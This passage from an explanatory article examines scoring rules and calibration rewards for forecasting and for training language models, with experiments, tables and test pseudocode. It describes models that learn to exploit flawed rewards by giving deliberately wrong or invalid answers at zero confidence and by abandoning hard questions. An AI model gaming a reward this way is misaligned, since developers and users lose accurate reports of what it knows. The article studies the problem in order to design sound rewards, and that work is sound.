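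The proof covers less than the claim. It treats the model's accuracy as a fixed target when calculating how calibration would change the model, so it leaves out that an overconfident model can also become better calibrated by being right more often. It doesn't describe Damani and colleagues' reward either, because that reward scores each answer separately. If an overconfident model reports 0.9 for every answer, the Brier loss is 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong, so the Brier term favors right answers. If the model is very underconfident, the Brier term favors wrong answers. At a report of 0.2, for example, the loss is 0.64 for a right answer and 0.04 for a wrong one, but the extra point for correctness outweighs the difference.

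Ma and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with several rewards and tested it on five sets of competition mathematics problems. Their own method is called DCPO.

| Training | Average accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, confidence taken from word probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| Correctness only, model states its confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| Correctness and Brier | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

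The correctness-trained model was three points less accurate when asked to state its confidence. The fair comparison for the Brier reward is therefore 57.4%, a gap of only 0.9 points. The Brier reward did better on three of the five tests and worse on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems a year. The drop on the 2024 edition, from 40.0% to 32.8%, is about two problems. The coding results are stronger evidence of harm to accuracy, which fell from 32.0% to 26.7% on one benchmark and from 27.8% to 24.8% on another.

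DCPO rewards the words of the reasoning and answer only for correctness, and the words of the confidence report only for calibration. Without this separation, average accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and the ECE doubled to 0.258. The separation also closes the loophole that makes hacking possible, because the words of a wrong answer no longer get any reward for making a low confidence report accurate.

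However, DCPO's reward for confidence isn't proper. The reward is the negative of the distance between the reported confidence and a target. The target is a weighted average of the answer's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of the model's answers to that question that were right. If the weights are equal and the model answers a question many times with a 70% chance of being right each time, the target is 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. The model then gets the highest expected reward by reporting 0.85, the more likely target, instead of 0.7.

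Some researchers have avoided the problem by applying a proper score to the confidence alone. Damani and colleagues repeated their Brier-only training but applied the reward only to the words that analyze and state the confidence. Accuracy was then 62.0% instead of zero, although the ECE of 0.08 was worse than the 0.03 from their combined reward. *ConfTuner* (2025) trains the confidence with a version of the Brier loss, and proves that this loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the available confidence value closest to its true chance of being right.

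Even the log score can work if something else rewards good answers. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to diagnose four abdominal diseases. Training alternated between teaching it the correct diagnoses directly, rewarding its confidence with the log score, and rewarding its choice of medical tests. The accuracy of its working diagnoses rose from 75.7% to 81.9%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.069 to 0.037.

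### What models do when told the rule

In all of these experiments, training shaped the model's behavior gradually. A model that understood scoring rules could change its answers as soon as someone told it how they would be scored.

In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues added the scoring rule to each SimpleQA question, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer, and tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, every model's total score was negative, so each would have done better by never answering. This means that fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave were right with a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% with a penalty of 9.

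The models therefore responded to the rule but didn't exploit it well. Their response also isn't good evidence of strategic thinking, because prompts of this kind include instructions on what to do. One example gives the points for right and wrong answers, then instructs the model to abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be correct. A model can follow that instruction without working out why doing so would improve its expected score.

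One prompt in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) gives the model a candidate answer and the probability that it is correct, states the rule, and asks whether the model will answer or abstain. The model doesn't have to judge its own knowledge, so any mistake must come from applying the rule. Other prompts express the same 75% threshold in different words, which can show whether a model is responding to the incentive or to the phrasing.

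Researchers have also told models how their probability reports will be scored. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) asks models for the probability that a patient has some condition, with and without a warning that squared error will determine the score. Since squared error already rewards honesty, a model that changed its report after this warning might only be taking more care. Announcing absolute error would be a clearer test for gaming, because a strategic model that believed the probability was 70% would then report 100%.

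In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), models play a game in which they judge how reliable a reporter is. Telling a model that it would be judged on accuracy, without giving it any data for assessing accuracy, made the results worse in most cases. Results improved when the model's reliability estimate was scored in every round with a quadratic rule, like the Brier score, and the model was told whether the report had been true. That feedback also gives the model information about the reporter, so it may explain more of the improvement than the score does.

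### Learned habits and deliberate strategies

The training experiments show that models can learn to exploit a flawed reward, but a model doesn't need to understand the reward, or even know it exists, to do this. In the five-option task, an honest guess that is right about a third of the time has an expected log reward of about −0.3, while the invalid answer gets 0. If the model gives the invalid answer even occasionally, training will make it more common.

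Damani and colleagues print one answer from the log-trained model. Before giving −1, the model writes that "there is no data to predict the next draw", and it doesn't mention the reward. One would expect this from a learned habit, but it doesn't rule out a strategy, since a model's written reasoning can leave out what led to its answer. Changing the announced reward after training would give better evidence. A habit of giving up should persist, while a model calculating its best response should start trying again as soon as trying brought a higher reward.

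Some evidence suggests that models choose which questions to abandon. Accuracy fell most on hard questions, as it would if the models could predict where they were likely to fail, but this pattern has appeared clearly in only a few small models and on one altered set of questions. It is unclear how far the results apply to the largest models, which might recognize a loophole more easily but would also gain less by abandoning questions, because they would be right more often.

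These training experiments found no case of a model deliberately misstating a probability to raise its score, and nobody appears to have documented one in live forecasting either. Paleka and colleagues were unsure whether current models try to top leaderboards by gambling on a cause shared by several questions.

Most forecasting benchmarks don't have the loophole that these models exploited. When a ForecastBench question is about whether an event will happen by a certain date, the model can't replace the event with one that is sure not to happen. But a benchmark does have the loophole if it lets forecasters name their own answer and scores only their confidence in it. If asked who will win next year's Nobel Prize in Physics, a model could name someone who died decades ago, report a confidence of 0%, and get a perfect Brier score.

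## How can a designer test a score and repair it?

The models that learned to answer wrongly on purpose were exploiting a fault in the score that a short calculation would have exposed. Before using a score, a designer can assume a belief and search for a report that has a better expected score under that belief than the honest one. The search should use the code that will produce the real scores, because clipping, rounding and error handling can make a proper formula improper.

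### Testing a score on one question

For a yes/no question, the test needs only the score's two formulas, S(q,1) and S(q,0):

1. List beliefs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and add some extreme ones such as 0.001 and 0.999.
2. For each belief p, calculate p·S(q,1) + (1−p)·S(q,0) for reports q from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001.
3. Compare the best result with the result for q = p. If another report does better, the score is improper. If another report ties, the score isn't strictly proper.

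The search has to cover the whole range of reports. If the log score has a floor at log 0.01 and the forecaster's belief is 2%, the honest report has an expected score of −0.098, while a report of 0% does better, at −0.092. A designer who tried only nearby reports, such as 1% and 3%, would miss this problem because both score worse than the honest report.

If the score is smooth, its slopes give a quicker check. Write S′ for the rate at which the score, as a reward, changes when the report rises, and calculate

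S′(q,1)/(1−q) and −S′(q,0)/q.

If these two numbers are equal and positive at every q between 0 and 1, the score is strictly proper. Call their common value w(q). A forecaster with belief p who raises its report from q then gains at the rate

p(1−q)·w(q) − (1−p)q·w(q) = (p − q)·w(q),

which is positive below p and negative above it. Both numbers are 2 for the Brier score. For absolute error they are 1/(1−q) and 1/q, which agree only at one half.

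With many options, a full grid of reports becomes too large to search. The designer can instead draw beliefs at random and, for each one, test reports that move a little probability between each pair of options, as well as drastic reports such as certainty in the most likely option. Testing that last report would have revealed the flaw in the flu contests' near-miss score.

### Testing a score on a whole data set

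Some metrics, such as calibration error, have no value for a single question that a designer could check separately. Here the designer has to simulate:

1. Choose a set of true probabilities that resembles the benchmark's questions.
2. Draw outcomes from them thousands of times.
3. Score several strategies on the same outcomes: honest reports, sharpened reports (moved towards 0 or 1), flattened reports (moved towards the average) and one constant report.
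4. Compare the average scores.

Suppose a designer adds expected calibration error (ECE) to the Brier score, hoping to reward both accuracy and calibration. The table gives the expected total, where lower is better, for two sets of 100 independent questions. In each set, half the questions have the higher probability and half have the lower.

| Strategy | True chances 90% and 10% | True chances 55% and 45% |
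|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.123 | 0.304 |
| Sharpened by 5 points | 0.146 | 0.319 |
| Flattened halfway to 50% | 0.330 | 0.308 |
| 50% on every question | 0.274 | 0.290 |

Honest reports score clearly better on the easy questions, but on the hard ones a forecaster can improve its score by reporting the same probability for both groups, even when it has evidence that they differ. Doing so reduces ECE by more than it raises the Brier score. A designer who tested only the easy questions would have approved the metric. Ranking forecasters by the Brier score alone, and publishing ECE beside it, fixes the problem.

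Kučinskas and colleagues ran a calculation of this kind for the Brier Index, using independent questions that each had a 70% probability. A tougher test would use different probabilities and make some outcomes depend on a common cause. If forecasters care mainly about coming first, the simulation should include rivals and count wins instead of averaging scores. If a score fails only in that version, the designer may need to change the prize, for example to a lottery weighted by performance.

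### Testing a training reward

Besides changing its probability, a model in training can change its answer, refuse, or produce output the scoring program can't read, so the search has to include all of these.

Suppose a developer gives 1 point for a right answer and, to emphasize calibration, subtracts 1.5 times the Brier loss on the stated confidence. The developer scores refusals at −0.2 to discourage them. Unreadable output scores −1.5, the lowest score a readable answer can get. In the pseudocode, c is the chance that the model's best answer is right.

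```
right(q)   = 1 - 1.5*(1 - q)^2
wrong(q)   = -1.5*q^2
refuse     = -0.2
unreadable = -1.5

for c in 0, 0.01, ..., 1:
    honest  = c*right(c) + (1 - c)*wrong(c)
    options = [("refuse", refuse), ("unreadable", unreadable)]
    for q in 0, 0.01, ..., 1:
        add ("best answer, confidence q",
             c*right(q) + (1 - c)*wrong(q)) to options
        add ("wrong on purpose, confidence q",
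             wrong(q)) to options
    choice, value = the option with the highest value
    if value > honest + 0.000001:
        print c, choice, value - honest
```

The program prints a line for every c from 0.01 to 0.33, and on every line the best choice is a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. An honest attempt has an expected reward of 1.5c² − 0.5c, which is negative when c is below one third, while the deliberately wrong answer always gets 0. The largest gain from answering wrongly instead of honestly is about 0.04, when c is 0.17.

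Lowering the weight on the Brier loss from 1.5 to 1 gives Damani and colleagues' reward. An honest attempt then earns c², and the program prints nothing.

The developer may still want the model to refuse when it is unsure. With the repaired reward, giving t² for a refusal makes refusing the best choice whenever c is below t, so a threshold of 50% requires a refusal reward of 0.25. Rewarding refusals also lets the developer see when the model gives up. In the original design, a model that gave up got a higher reward by disguising this as a wrong answer than by saying "I don't know".

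A developer who changes the reward should also check what score unreadable output receives. Turtel and colleagues use the spherical score and give unreadable output 0, which is lower than the score of any valid forecast. If someone switched their program to the Brier reward but left that 0 unchanged, it would be the highest possible reward, and a model would do best by giving unreadable output whenever an event was uncertain.

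The penalty for an unreadable forecast should be no milder than the worst valid reward, but a very harsh penalty causes a problem in group-relative training. If seven forecasts get log scores of about −0.5 and an unreadable one gets −8, the group average is about −1.44, so all seven get a large positive advantage, including the poor ones.

### Choosing among strictly proper rules

Several rules will pass these tests. The choice among them depends on who will use the forecasts, because each rule is a weighted total of the losses of people who act at different probability thresholds. The weight is the w from the slope test. In *The theory of proper scoring rules*, from the documentation for the scoringrules software library, someone with threshold c loses c by taking a needless precaution and 1−c by failing to take a necessary one.

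If the true probability is p and the report is q, only people with thresholds between p and q make the wrong decision, and each loses |c − p| on average, where c is that person's threshold. Adding up these losses, using the rule's weight for each threshold, gives the expected loss from the error.

If an event has a probability of 0.01, the Brier and log scores rank reports of 0.001 and 0.03 in opposite orders. Under the Brier score, 0.001 has the smaller excess loss, 0.00008 against 0.0004, because it is closer to 0.01 in percentage points. Under the log score, 0.03 has the smaller excess loss, 0.0092 nats against 0.0141, because the score weights each threshold c by 1/(c(1−c)). This weight grows so quickly near zero that the thresholds between 0.1% and 1% together count about twice as much as those between 1% and 3%.

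*Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) cites Savage's result that the Brier score is the only strictly proper rule, up to scale, whose expected penalty depends solely on the distance between the report and the true probability.

The Brier score suits public leaderboards whose readers act at many different probability thresholds, and payments that must stay within fixed limits. Because the score is bounded, no single surprise can ruin a forecaster's average. The log score suits betting and forecasts of rare disasters, where a risk of one in a hundred calls for different precautions than a risk of one in a thousand. But it needs a rule for reports of 0 and 1, and a few bad misses can decide a ranking.

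A designer who knows the relevant thresholds can build a rule around them. The beta scores that Turtel and colleagues tested use weights proportional to

c^(α−1) · (1−c)^(β−1).

Setting α and β to 1 gives the Brier score, up to scale. Setting them to 2 and 8 puts the most weight at 12.5%, which might suit a health agency that issues warnings near that level of risk. Putting all the weight on one threshold would go too far, because the score would then distinguish reports only by which side of the threshold they were on. Giving every threshold some weight matters even more in training, as the poor results from Beta(8,8) suggest.

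A designer can make the same kind of choice for forecasts of numbers. The threshold-weighted CRPS gives some cut-offs more weight than others. If a hospital is in trouble only above 1,000 cases, the designer can count only the cut-offs above 1,000. To do this, the designer replaces every value below 1,000 with 1,000, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then calculates the ordinary CRPS. The resulting score is still proper, but it does not distinguish forecasts that differ only below 1,000. Scoring only the occasions when cases exceeded 1,000 would not be proper, because it would give outcomes unequal weights and so reward forecasters for exaggerating.

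### Missing forecasts

Models sometimes crash, time out or refuse to answer, and people skip questions. A designer has to decide how to score missing forecasts, and that choice can give forecasters a reason to skip questions on purpose.

Dropping the question from the average gives the strongest invitation, because it creates the incentive to skip hard questions that Sempere and Lawsen identified.

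A designer can remove the incentive to skip questions by scoring each skipped question as if the forecaster had submitted a default probability announced beforehand. Skipping is then equivalent to submitting the default, and under a strictly proper score no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's belief. On a yes-or-no question, a default of 0.5 gives a Brier loss of 0.25 whatever the outcome. On a question with several options, the equivalent default gives every option the same probability.

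Filling in the market price is also safe by that argument, but it gives a forecaster with no skill the market's accuracy. Dominus found that 239 of the 273 ForecastBench entries in August 2026 scored no better than the price on the due date.

| Treatment under the Brier score | When skipping pays |
|---|---|
| Drop the question | When p(1−p) is above the forecaster's average loss |
| Fill in 0.5 | Never |
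| Fill in the market price | Never, but a forecaster with no skill gets the market's score |
| Count it as average performance | When the forecaster expects to do worse than average |
| Fixed loss of 0.16 | When the belief is between 20% and 80% |
| Fixed loss of 1 | Never |

*Measuring Judgment Quality* belongs in the fourth row.

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) multiplied each tournament forecaster's normalized accuracy by the share of questions they had answered, so someone who answered half the questions kept half of their lead over the average. This removes the reward for answering only a few easy questions, but a forecaster who expects to be below average on a question still gains by skipping it.

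A large fixed loss prevents skipping but also heavily penalizes forecasts missed by accident. Suppose a server failure causes a model with an average Brier loss of 0.10 to miss 5% of its questions. Filling in 0.5 for each missing forecast raises its average to 0.108, while assigning a loss of 1 raises it to 0.145. For most leaderboards, filling in 0.5 is the better compromise. Where nearly all events are rare, even 0.5 is harsh, and the designer can instead fill in a base rate fixed in advance.

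Forecasts can also be missing for reasons nobody chose, such as models joining a benchmark in different months. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), a guide to evaluation software, recommends comparing each pair of models only on the forecasts that both made. ForecastBench instead adjusts scores for question difficulty. Dominus reports that in simulations by the Forecasting Research Institute, the adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.81 for a peer score and 0.64 for the plain Brier score.

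Neither method is safe if forecasters choose their questions. Dominus found that when the market's Brier score was one unit higher, the average forecaster's was only about two thirds of a unit higher. The adjustment subtracts the whole unit, so an entrant who could choose would gain by answering questions on which the market is unsure.

A score can also encourage people to answer too many questions. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes complaints that many Metaculus questions at the time gave points even to a forecaster who was as wrong as possible. The rule was proper, so anyone who answered could expect the most points by reporting an honest probability, but it also rewarded people for answering questions they hadn't thought about.

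### Questions that have not resolved

A designer can't compute an ordinary score for a forecast about whether people will reach Mars by 2030 until the question resolves. Witkowski and colleagues proposed scoring the forecast against a stand-in for the outcome, which they call a proxy. If the report is q and the proxy is r, the loss is (q − r)². Its expected value is the squared distance between q and the proxy's average, plus a term that doesn't depend on q.

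The best report is therefore the average value that the forecaster expects the proxy to take. The score is strictly proper exactly when that average equals the true probability. If a proxy averages 0.75 when the true probability is 0.70, the best report is 0.75. The actual outcome, coded 0 or 1, is always an unbiased proxy because its average is the true probability.

Their proxy was the average forecast m of everyone on the question, pushed towards 0 or 1 by the formula

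m² / (m² + (1−m)²).

The push toward certainty turns an average of 0.70 into 0.84. This makes sense when people hold different pieces of evidence. Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and both are equally likely. Two people each flip it once in private, and both see heads. Each should give the next flip a 68% chance of heads, but someone who knew about both flips would say 76%. If the two had watched the same flip, 68% would be right and any push would be a mistake.

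Witkowski and colleagues tried this on 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. For pairs of forecasters, they used 30 questions to pick the better one, then checked the choice against actual outcomes on 30 others. Choices based on the proxy matched 65% of the time, compared with 71% for choices based on outcomes. Because the check was itself noisy, they estimated that the proxy identified the truly better forecaster 73% of the time and outcomes did so 82% of the time. With four questions or fewer, the proxy did slightly better than outcomes, presumably because a single yes or no is so noisy.

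Hege and Kutyniok (2026), in *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes*, applied the idea to language models, scoring each one against a combination of the other models' forecasts. The proxy scores correlated strongly with Brier scores on resolved questions. They predicted future performance almost as well as past Brier scores did and varied less over time. Simple averages and medians of the forecasts sometimes worked poorly, while averaging the logarithms of the odds and then moving the result further from 0.5 worked consistently. Averaging log-odds gives a confident model more influence. For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.99, the log-odds average is 0.91, while the simple average is 0.75.

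These correlations come from models that had no reason to match the proxy. A model that had a reason would report its best guess of what the others will report. If it has found evidence that justifies 0.9 but expects the proxy to be 0.6, honestly reporting 0.9 has an expected loss 0.09 higher than reporting 0.6. If every model reported 1 on every question, all of them would get a perfect score and none could improve its score by changing its reports.

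This problem is worse when the models are similar, because models trained on much the same text are likely to share mistakes. A model that avoids a shared mistake looks like the worst of the group until the question resolves. Moving the average further from 0.5 then counts the same evidence several times. If ten near-copies all forecast 0.3 when the right probability is 0.6, the proxy is 0.16. A designer can leave out the model being scored and its close relatives, use proxy scores only as provisional results, and replace them as outcomes arrive. Training on proxy scores would directly reward models for agreeing with the group.

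*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* describes another early signal that doesn't require other models. If a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, a trader could sell it both bets for a total of $1.20 and pay out at most $1. The size of this guaranteed profit measures how inconsistent the forecasts are, and it correlated strongly with later Brier scores. The measure is useful as a warning sign but unsuitable as a basis for rewards, because a forecaster can be perfectly consistent without knowing anything, for example by giving both parties 50% in every election.

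### Forecasts that are ranges of probabilities

A forecaster with little evidence may prefer to say that the chance of rain is between 50% and 70% rather than name one number. The expected score of a report then depends on which probability in that range the forecaster uses to calculate it. At 50% the best single report is 0.5, and at 70% it is 0.7, so the forecaster has no clear best choice.

*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) shows that a score alone can't encourage honest reports when the forecast is a range of probabilities. Unless the forecaster knows how the decision maker will turn the range into a decision, the only proper scores are constant ones, which reward every report equally.

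Announcing the method only partly solves the problem. If the decision maker always uses the middle of the range, the forecaster can work out that a range of 50–70% will be scored as 60%. But a range of 40–80% has the same middle and gets the same score, so the forecaster has no reason to report the right width.

Singh and colleagues make honesty the forecaster's only best strategy again by choosing at random how to turn a reported range into a single number, and telling the forecaster only the odds of each method. For example, the decision maker might use the low end of the range half the time and the high end otherwise, and apply the Brier score to whichever number it uses. If the forecaster also calculates its expected score from the low end of its own range in the first case and the high end in the second, it does best by reporting both ends honestly. The guarantee depends on the forecaster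 adopting the decision maker's method. A forecaster that privately settles on 60% and calculates every expected score from it will do best by reporting 60% as both ends of the range.
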